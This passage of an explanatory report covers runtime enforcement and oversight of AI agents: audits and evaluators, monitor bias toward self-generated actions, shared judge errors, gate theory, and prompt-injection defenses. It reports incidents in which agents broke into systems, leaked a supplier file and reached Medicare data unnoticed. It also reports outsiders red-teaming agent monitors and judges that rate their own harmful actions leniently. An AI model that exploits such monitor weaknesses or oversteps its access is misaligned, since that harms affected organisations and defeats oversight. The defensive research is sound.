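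The case is about disclosure. It does not show that a platform blocks too little in order to please customers, because the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had no customers using it. For the company with the invoice agent, the case shows that a platform may know about a failure for weeks before the people it affects do. The company would see a bad payment to Harlow on its bank statement, but it would have no comparable way to discover that the agent had leaked the supplier file. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. Such a rule would raise *d* for every platform, so a platform that reported its incidents would not lose business to rivals that kept theirs secret.

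### What pushes platforms to enforce

Incidents are expensive for the company whose agents cause them. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. Kwon told the inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment (getting models to do what people intend) had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

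Reputation can be added to the formula as an amount *R* that the platform loses whenever a violation becomes public, which makes the threshold *b*/(*sL* + *R*). For the platform that bears a tenth of the £5,000, an *R* of £4,500 would bring the threshold back down to 0.5%. But *R* depends on somebody noticing the violation and caring about it. It is larger for a break-in at a government website, which leads to a call from the prime minister, than for an overpayment to one printer. Platforms would therefore probably enforce rules against hacking more strictly than their customers' spending limits.

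Customers can also raise *s* directly. If the contract made the platform refund every forbidden payment that its check let through, the platform would bear the direct loss and have reason to block at 0.5%, though it would probably charge more. Competition may have some of the same effect, because platforms now sell governance as a feature. Dunlap describes customers struggling to keep track of hundreds or thousands of agents, and reports that ServiceNow recently bought Armis, a security company that feeds into its product for controlling agents.

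Vendors of outside enforcement sell more when customers are worried, and analysts such as Forrester also make money from the subject. The formula applies to these vendors too, because they lose customers if their products interrupt too many agents and, unless their contracts say otherwise, they don't pay for the £5,000 mistake. Separate ownership removes the platform's reason to be lenient but may give the vendor a similar one.

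### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A checker has a stronger reason to be lenient when the party it checks can hire and fire it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect in a randomized experiment in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly emissions audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

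The system required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what the researchers estimated the measurements would cost, so some auditors were apparently not taking them.

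The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions and put a random half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a plant could not pick a lenient auditor or withhold the fee. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

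Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audits had reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was not, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report such a false reading, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the difference held when the researchers compared each firm with itself. The new rules had therefore not simply attracted more honest firms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

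Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could pay the auditor on the side for a good report, and if auditors were not randomly assigned, one known for leniency would still win business. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors.

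The invoice agent's owner loses money when its enforcer passes a bad payment, whereas a polluting plant gains from a false pass because its neighbors breathe the smoke. An enforcer that the company chooses and pays therefore has a customer who wants accuracy. The Gujarat problem returns if the platform picks and pays the checker, or if the harm falls on outsiders. Services Australia was such an outsider, because it had no contract with OpenAI and no say in how anyone checked the agent. The company's daily dummy payments would also be a simple equivalent of repeat readings, since they would test the enforcer without relying on the enforcer's own report.

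### Audits, an accord and embedded evaluators

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI developers, through a law known as SB 315. From 1 January 2028, each large developer of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, must hire an independent auditor every year, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for a public safety framework, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls. California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits. Developers there only have to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

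Compared with the Gujarat experiment, the Illinois audit only partly removes the auditor's conflict of interest. The auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. The developer also decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets or security, before it sends the report to the state. It must keep the full version, but the law doesn't explicitly give any state body a right to it. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, is closer to the Gujarat design because the government would license and oversee the auditors, though developers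 would still hire them.

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on the models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The first layer comes closest to runtime enforcement, since it asks companies to ensure that their models do not get into other people's systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, how its models are tested. Microsoft and Amazon,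 which sell agent platforms, did not sign the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than the auditors in Gujarat did.

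METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has better terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic has waived its right to block what METR publishes. It can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can publicly explain what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees. By contrast, evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need permission to publish.

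METR takes no payment for this work, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens to use them. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so money is less of a worry than access, which a company can withdraw. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stood by its conclusions but said it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A customer choosing between two platforms would want those comparisons. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and AI companies.

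Evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees were dismissed for violating its rules on sensitive information.

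None of these arrangements blocks an action. An auditor who has approved a developer's controls cannot stop a payment months later. The Illinois law covers developers of frontier models, so it would not apply to a company that only builds an orchestration layer around someone else's model. Outsiders come closest to runtime enforcement when they attack a monitor to find out what it misses. A METR researcher spent three weeks doing this to some of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring in March 2026. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Like Gujarat's repeat readings, they relied on outsiders' own measurements instead of a review of the company's. However, they tested monitors of the companies' own agents, and a customer needs the same kind of test on the product it buys, such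 as the one Apollo Research ran on auto mode.

### A judge that makes the agent's mistakes

A model can also be lenient toward the platform's agent when nobody has a commercial reason to want leniency. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested whether language models rate an action more favorably when it appears to be their own. The experiments kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the user supplied the action in a new conversation. In the other versions, the action was part of the model's own current or earlier reply.

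The ten models tended to rate an action more favorably when it appeared in their own reply, though not every model did so in every setting. In one setting, the monitor was five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed a planted malicious instruction when the patch appeared in its own reply. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

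Ratings rose the most for bad work. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated code patches that passed their tests from patches that failed, using the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated above a randomly chosen failing one. This probability was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Letting the models reason more did not consistently help.

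Telling the model that it had written the action was not enough to produce the bias, so hiding the author's name would not remove it, but judging the action in a fresh conversation largely does. This counts against a harness that asks the agent mid-task whether the payment it has just proposed is within the rules. It counts much less against auto mode and auto-review, which hand the action to a separate judge. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weak or absent for other people's, so a vendor that tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples will overestimate how well it checks its own actions.

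A fresh conversation cannot remove errors that the judge and the agent have in common. If both misread the same smudged invoice, the judge approves the mistake in good faith. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. In the simpler version on which they build, *c*_obs is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent, and similarity is

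*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

A *k* of 0 means the two models' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a *k* of 1 means the models fail on the same cases. If each model errs at a rate *e*, the share of cases in which both fail is *e*² + *k* *e*(1 − *e*). Suppose the agent misreads 10% of invoices and the judge, reading the same invoices, also fails on 10%. Out of 1,000 invoices, both fail on 10 if their errors are independent, and on 55 if *k* is 0.5. The judge's error rate is the same in both cases, so a vendor could publish it truthfully without revealing how many mistakes get through.

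Goel and colleagues refined this measure to use the probabilities that models give to each answer. They then had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation arises because better models both score higher and resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but was still significant for all nine judges. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

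In a further comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, buying the judge from another company will provide less independent judgement over time. The evidence comes from exam questions rather than tool calls, and from models released around 2024. It is also correlational, because the researchers could not test the cause directly by making a model less similar to others without changing its abilities.

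Shared errors do not affect the £5,000 limit if code adds up the payments. For the vaguer question of whether the clerk meant to include an old invoice, the company could run the agent and each candidate judge on a few hundred past payments with known answers and measure how much their errors overlap. It would then choose the judge that catches the most of the agent's mistakes without blocking too many good payments. That judge may not have the lowest overall error rate or come from a different vendor.

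## Checking before, during and after an action

Even the best judge can block only an action that hasn't happened yet. A company can check its agent at four moments: before a task starts, before each action takes effect, while an action runs, and afterwards. Later checks have more information but fewer ways to prevent harm. When the invoice agent starts work, the company doesn't know which invoices it will try to pay. The bank statement shows the payment to Harlow Print, but only after Harlow Print has received the money.

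### Before the task starts

Some rules need so little information that software can apply them before the agent does anything. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, treat each policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

whose result is the probability that an action would break the policy. *A* is what the company has on record about the agent, *P* is the path of steps the agent has taken so far, *s*\* is the action it now proposes, and Σ is a record that all the company's agents share. A policy that depends only on *A* can give its answer before the task starts. Three of their eight sample policies do.

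| Policy | What it checks | Inputs | Possible before the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | the agent matches its registered version | *A* | yes |
| Documentation | the record names a purpose, a risk class and an owner | *A* | yes |
| Time restriction | the agent runs only in its permitted hours | *A* | yes |
| Personal data | a privacy check came before any use of personal data | *P*, *s*\* | no |
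| Approval | a person approved before a high-risk agent acts externally | *A*, *P*, *s*\* | no |
| Data leaving the company | how sensitive the data read so far is | *P*, *s*\*, Σ | no |
| Information barrier | the agent has not touched both sides of a barrier | *A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ | no |
| Execution bounds | how many steps the agent has taken | *P* | no |

The results of two of the three early checks can go out of date. An agent that starts a task at 5:55 may still be making payments at 7:00, outside the permitted hours. The integrity check compares a fingerprint of the agent's definition with the registered one, but Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to run code can rewrite its prompts or add tools during a task. The company would have to repeat both checks as the agent works. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and its example implementation is a product of Kyvvu, a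 company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with.

A check at the start can also examine the combination of tools the agent will have. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which every tool has a policy listing the most sensitive data it handles, whether that data may leave the company, and the networks on which the tool may run. Before a session begins, software merges the policies of all the requested tools and keeps the strictest value of each setting, so adding a tool can never loosen the result. The software has to merge the whole set rather than compare tools in pairs, because every pair among three tools can have a permitted network in common even when no network is open to all three.

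In the default mode, every tool needs clearance for the most sensitive data that any of the others handles. With a sample catalog of 16 policies, this mode rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples, while a looser mode rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These rates depend on the mix of policies in the catalog and don't measure how often agents would be rejected in actual use. Both modes forbid combining confidential data with a tool that sends data outside the company. If the company marked its suppliers' bank details as confidential, the invoice agent could never start, because it reads those details and sends payments to an outside bank.

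The design is this strict because a check at the start has to cover the worst case of what the agent might read. A second stage therefore tracks what the agent actually reads. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent reads public documents, queries employees' salaries and then tries to upload a file to an outside service. The system blocks the upload and ends the session.

The company can also check its rules before the task. Ray examines whether a program can always determine if a set of rules would ever block anything, which is a basic test for a mistyped policy. No program can always do this if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and may test each for zero. A program can always find the answer for daily caps per recipient and for rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws access", though it may be slow in the worst case. This guarantee requires totals that only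 increase, so it doesn't cover the reservation ledger described earlier, which releases money when a payment fails.

Rules that look sensible one at a time may also block too much together. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all policies as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π*ₙ*)

so ten policies that each give a harmless payment a 7% chance of being a violation produce a combined score of 52%. They recommend running a new policy in a mode that only logs what it would have done, and checking the log before turning enforcement on.

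Separation from the platform is useful at this stage mainly for the integrity check, because an agent should not verify its own definition. The check also requires access to that definition. The company cannot fingerprint the purchasing agent because that agent runs on its vendor's machines, and the vendor could change the model or the prompts at any time.

### What a gate can enforce

Most runtime enforcers act just before an action takes effect. Ray calls such an enforcer a gate. It receives each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. The theory of what a gate can enforce comes from earlier work on ordinary programs. Ray recounts that Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties.

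A safety property is a policy whose every violation happens at some definite step, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, if a sequence of actions *x* breaks the policy *P*, then there is a number *n* such that

no sequence that begins with *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ* satisfies *P*

The £5,000 daily limit on payments to Harlow is a safety property. If the agent has already paid Harlow £3,200 that day and pays another £2,400, the second payment violates the limit, and no later action can change that.

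In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold an action back and insert it later. They called such monitors edit automata. Ray's first theorem implies that a gate can enforce fewer policies than edit automata can. A gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's record of past actions is enough to determine whether the next action would violate it. Enforcing a policy here means never letting a violation through and never blocking or changing an action in a sequence that complies. The theorem also assumes that any outside facts the gate looks up, such as whether an account belongs to Harlow, are correct.

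Ray's example of a policy that a gate cannot enforce is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. At this company, the confirmation could be a notice that the agent emails to the supplier. Suppose the agent proposes to pay Harlow £1,800. If the gate allows the payment and the agent never sends the notice, the gate cannot take the money back. If the gate blocks the payment, it may block one that the agent would have confirmed. Waiting for more evidence doesn't help, because the policy sets no deadline and the agent could always send the notice later.

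An edit automaton avoids the dilemma by holding the payment until the agent has produced the notice, then releasing both. This is harder with real tools than in theory, because the agent may need the bank's reference number to write the notice, and the bank doesn't issue one until it receives the payment.

The company can often replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce. "No new payment until the notice for the last one has gone out" is a safety property, and the gate enforces it by refusing the next payment. The new rule is slightly weaker, because the day's final payment could still go without a notice. A gate can't enforce a one-hour deadline for the notice, even though missing the deadline is a definite violation. Refusing actions doesn't keep the hour from running out, and when it does, there may be no proposed action to refuse. Some other component would have to send the notice.

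Ray also shows that a gate cannot enforce more policies by replacing a bad action with a safer one, although doing so can save useful work. The theorem applies equally to a hook in the harness and to the custodian of the bank key, if both have the same record and can look up the same facts. Moving a gate out of the platform therefore does not by itself let it enforce new kinds of policies. It helps only if the gate gets a more complete record or becomes harder to bypass.

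### Checks that use the agent's history

VIGIL, the system that Li and colleagues built to enforce the written rules of agents' add-on packages, shows how much a good record can matter. Ordinary code first turns each tool call into an entry with the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded and a short extract of the output. A language model then translates the written rules into a formal language, using the names that appear in those entries. A rule can require one entry to come before another and tie the two to the same value. For the invoice agent, one such rule could be

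prec(pay ∧ account = *x*, look_up ∧ account = *x*)

which permits a payment to account *x* only after the agent has looked up that same account in the supplier records. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the rule with the entries and identifies the call at fault.

VIGIL checks "only after" rules before the call runs, so it can block the call. It checks "must be followed by" rules when the run ends, for the reason shown in Ray's example.

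Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. The other systems received policies derived from the same written rules.

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Benign runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model that reads the whole record | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which lists permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Three misses in 72 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 12%. The researchers also selected runs whose documentation contained an enforceable rule, which suits a system built to enforce such rules. On two other benchmarks, where a violation is usually visible in a single call, VIGIL barely beat the best alternative. On a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms, it scored 94.2% against 94.1% on one benchmark and 96.3% against 96.0% on the other. Memory seems to help a great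 deal with rules about order but very little with other rules.

In one of the violations VIGIL missed, a rule required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original. A script did both within one tool call, so neither step appeared in the record. One of the false alarms occurred because a rule about bulk changes to a calendar lost the word "bulk" in translation, so VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event.

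VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds to check a run, and the translation took up over 90% of that time. A company could translate each package's rules once and reuse them, so that each check would need only the solver's time of about a quarter of a second.

In a further 216 runs with published packages, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as real violations. In one violation, an agent kept issuing Databricks commands without a successful version check, although its instructions told it to stop immediately if the software was out of date. The researchers replaced the outside programs with dummies, so the study tests VIGIL's decisions rather than its ability to prevent harm in live systems.

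Running totals are a simpler kind of memory. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), from Perplexity and Purdue University, describes a system with two kinds of limit. A language model extracts hard limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum total. Code blocks any call that would break one, and also blocks tools that similar tasks have not used. Soft thresholds cover the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text the model processes. The system sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of past runs of similar tasks. If a call would cross a threshold, the system holds it while the agent reconsiders, then raises the threshold by half.

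The soft thresholds therefore slow an unusual run without capping it. A threshold of 20 calls rises to 30 after the first interruption, 45 after the second, and about 152 after the fifth.

On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Du and colleagues also switched on the controls one after another, which shows how much of the effect came from memory.

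| Controls in force | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, telecom tasks in DTap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Hard limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| … and hard limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| … and a list of the usual tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| … and soft thresholds | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Limits on single actions accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks in both cases. Hard limits on totals more than halved the remaining attacks on AgentDyn but made little difference on the telecom tasks. The soft thresholds reduced attacks on AgentDyn, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom tasks, they left the attack rate unchanged, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 77.0% to 79.2%. At their best, attacks tuned against RATION succeeded in 12% to 16% of attempts. That fell to 1.2%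 when the researchers restored trusted copies of the tools' descriptions before each run, so a check at the start stopped most of the attacks that the checks before each action had missed.

Harlow's case needs a hard limit on a total, but RATION takes that limit from the user's request and counts only within one task. The clerk's request doesn't mention the finance director's £5,000 limit, and the morning's £3,200 belonged to another task. The company would have to supply the limit and carry the total over from one task to the next, much as it would with Dogwood's sessions.

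Ray's calculation for an invented two-step task gives a rough idea of how much memory helps a gate. When the risk of a violation was limited to 5%, the lowest expected cost for a gate that remembered everything was 0.551 in the model's units. The expected cost was 0.863 for a gate that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold. Because the task is artificial, the order of the three costs matters more than their size.

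Kaptein and colleagues point out that most of their policies require a gate to remember only a few values, such as the highest sensitivity of data read so far, whether a person has approved, and the number of steps. The gate can update these at every step and discard everything else, which helps keep it small, as Anderson requires.

Separating enforcement from orchestration helps when the relevant history is spread across several agents. Suppose the accounts agent reads confidential quotes from Harlow's competitors and then hands a task to the purchasing agent, which is negotiating with Harlow. Neither agent's own record shows a violation. Detecting one under the information-barrier policy requires the shared record Σ, which neither vendor's platform has in full.

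### Holding back the effects of a running action

The company can postpone its decision on some actions. Tether and Caper, for example, stage a command by running it in a copy of the workspace before its changes become permanent. VIGIL can work with a sandbox that returns to its last checkpoint after a violation so that the agent can make a new plan. Zhou and Zhang describe APPA, a system that uses isolated branches and controlled recovery so that a blocked step doesn't have to end the task.

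Staging gives an enforcer some of the power of an edit automaton. Suppose every change to the supplier file must have an entry in the change log. A plain gate would have to allow or refuse the change before the agent had written the entry. With staging, the agent can make the change in a copy, and the software commits the change and the entry together or discards both.

An agent can't stage a payment in a copy of the bank, but if the bank accepts payments as drafts, the agent can prepare them in the morning and a separate program can release them at four o'clock. Suppliers would be paid a few hours later, but the program could compare the whole batch with the daily limits, and so would check the £3,200 and £2,400 payments for Harlow together.

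Stopping an action halfway can leave it partly done and wrongly recorded. If a script is paying forty suppliers and an enforcer kills it after the seventeenth payment, the company's books may show none of the seventeen as paid, and someone who restarts the script could pay them twice. Ending the agent's access also doesn't cancel payments that the bank has already accepted, such as the one dated Friday in the earlier example.

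An enforcer can intervene in a running action only if it controls the files, the processes or the network. A hook that only starts a tool and waits for its result controls none of these, so putting enforcement outside the harness helps at this stage. Who supplies the enforcement matters less, since the sandboxes that come with Claude Code and Codex also act on running commands, even though the same companies make the agents.

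### Asking a person

An enforcer can request human approval at any of the four moments, most usefully before an action takes effect. Kaptein and colleagues object to treating approval as a complete solution because a busy group of agents can generate more requests than people can read properly. A reviewer may also approve a harmless last step even though the agent broke a rule on the way to it.

The time spent on approvals depends on which actions need them. In the earlier example of 1,000 monthly payments, reviewing each one for two minutes would take about 33 hours. Reviewing only the 80 payments to new payees would take less than three hours and would still include eight of the ten forbidden payments. The reviewer might not catch all eight, given that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of the requests they received.

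A rule that requires approval also has to specify what the approval covers. In Kaptein and colleagues' sample policy, a high-risk agent may act externally if an approval appears anywhere in its path. Under that wording, the clerk's approval of one payment would satisfy the rule for the next thirty-nine. Yu and colleagues' protocol avoids this by tying each signature to one exact payment, but the clerk then has to sign for each of the forty payments separately.

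Zhou and Zhang suggest a middle course. The company first authorizes the agent only to explore, in this case by reading the invoices and supplier records. The agent then submits all its proposed payments as one request. The clerk approves a list of forty names, accounts and amounts, and the custodian of the bank key compares each payment with the list. The clerk makes one decision, with most of the facts available, before any money has moved. The custodian still has to enforce the £5,000 limit, because a clerk reading a long list could easily miss that two entries for Harlow add up to £5,600.

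Ray's theorem extends to human approval only if the reviewer always answers correctly and every approved action is safe. A tired reviewer makes mistakes too, with their own rates of missing unsafe actions and blocking safe ones.

### Undoing an action afterwards

Checking afterwards is the only option when a vendor provides logs but no way to intercept the agent's actions. Kaptein and colleagues call this retrospective mode. It can raise an alert or stop the agent from starting its next task, but it can't prevent the action it detected.

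Checking after the action is enough for some rules. The policy that Ray uses to show the limits of a gate, that a notice must eventually follow every payment, is one of the easiest to enforce this way. A nightly program can list every payment that has no notice and send the missing notices. A late notice still satisfies the rule, so the repair is complete.

Other repairs do not fully undo the harm. Zhou and Zhang note that a compensating action such as a refund may help a company recover from a mistake, but cannot reverse an unauthorized disclosure. An invoice agent might make either kind of mistake.

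| What happened | Possible repair | What the repair leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow received £5,600 in a day | Harlow returns £600, or the company deducts it from the next invoice | some time without the money |
| The agent paid a forged invoice | the bank tries to recall the payment | possibly the whole loss, if the recipient has moved the money |
| The agent deleted the invoice folder | the company restores a backup | the loss of work since the last backup |
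| The agent emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger | the supplier opens a new account | the stranger still has the old details |

A repair is also a new action and can go wrong. Ordinary payment software gives each payment a fixed identifier, so a bank can recognize a second attempt and ignore it. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It could split the £2,400 into two payments of £1,200, or use another tool, and the bank would receive new identifiers. The company can reduce the risk of paying twice by tying payments to the invoice number outside the agent, and by having its software check with the bank what happened to the original request before the agent tries again.

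How much a company recovers often depends on how soon somebody notices. Someone who reviews an attack a week after it ends can explain it and help prevent the next one, but can no longer do much to stop it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR and Redwood Research published outside reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have taken as long as 55 days to notice what its agent had done.

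Separation is valuable after an action because the reviewer needs records that the agent and its platform did not write. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. For payments, the bank statement is such a record, and the company can compare it with the approved invoices every night without relying on the platform's log.

### When a gate costs less than later repair

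Whether to check an action beforehand or repair it later is partly a question of cost. Let *p* be the share of actions that break the policy and *L* the loss from each. If the company relies on later repair, it finds a violation with probability *d* and recovers a share *r* of the loss, so the average cost per action is *pL*(1 − *dr*). If it relies on a gate instead, the gate misses a share *m* of the violations and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the permitted actions, at a cost *c* each. The average cost is then *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fc*. The gate is cheaper if

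*pL*(1 − *dr* − *m*) > (1 − *p*)*fc*

Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is forbidden. The gate misses 10% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, and each wrong block costs £2 of somebody's time. If the company later finds 95% of the forbidden payments and recovers 90% of the money from those it finds, *dr* is 0.855, and the gate is worth having only if the average loss is more than about £2,220. If the company can recover nothing, that threshold drops to £111.

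On these numbers, repairing the error later is better for a £600 overpayment to Harlow, a supplier the company knows and will pay again next week. The gate is better for a forged £1,000 invoice, because the recipient will probably disappear with the money. Schneider and colleagues argue that a company can recover from blocking too much but not from blocking too little. That holds for leaked data and forged invoices, but a company can often recover an overpayment to a regular supplier.

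The formula is unfair to the gate in one respect. It assumes that a company with a gate gives up on later repair, so that it never recovers anything the gate misses. A sensible company would still read its bank statement. If the missed payments are as easy to find and recover as any others, adding a gate to later repair pays when

*pL*(1 − *dr*)(1 − *m*) > (1 − *p*)*fc*

and the break-even loss falls from £2,220 to about £766. The distinction matters even more for a weaker judge. With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode, a gate could never be cheaper than later repair under the original formula, however large the loss. As an addition, it would pay above about £830.

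False blocks matter as much as recovery. With the other assumptions unchanged, the table compares a judge that wrongly blocks 5% of permitted payments with coded rules that wrongly block 0.1%.

| Wrong blocks | Share of losses recovered later (*dr*) | Break-even loss, gate instead of repair | Break-even loss, gate as well as repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | £2,220 | £766 |
| 5% | none | £111 | £111 |
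| 0.1% | 85.5% | £44 | £15 |
| 0.1% | none | £2.22 | £2.22 |

A coded limit is therefore worth checking before almost any payment, even one that the company could easily get back. A judge that reads the conversation makes mistakes that are justified only when more is at stake. A more lenient judge would make fewer false blocks but let more attacks through. In Ray's AgentDojo test, a more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls, compared with 78% for the earlier judge, but it reduced successful attacks only from 45 to 30, which could be due to chance.

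The formula also leaves out what the agent does after a refusal. Ray's model of a full task includes this. Let *q* be the chance that a particular payment is forbidden, and let Γ be the amount by which a refusal raises the expected cost of everything that follows, compared with allowing the payment. With *L* and *c* as the costs of a violation and a wrong block, the best rule refuses the payment if

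*qL* − (1 − *q*)*c* ≥ Γ

For a payment with a 1% chance of being forbidden and a possible loss of £5,000, the left side is about £48. If the agent usually asks the clerk after a refusal, Γ is perhaps a pound or two, and the gate should refuse. If the agent tends to try something else that is forbidden, the gate may miss the new attempt, and Γ could exceed £48. In that case, the company should pause the agent or call a person instead of refusing the single payment. The company has to run the agent with the gate on to estimate Γ.

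Averages can also mislead when a few losses are very large. The formula gives the same result for one loss of £200,000 as for a hundred losses of £2,000, but a small company might survive the hundred smaller losses and be ruined by the single large one. The company therefore has reason to use a gate for payments of that size even when repair is cheaper on average, and to put the gate beside the bank key, where a fault in the agent's platform cannot switch it off.
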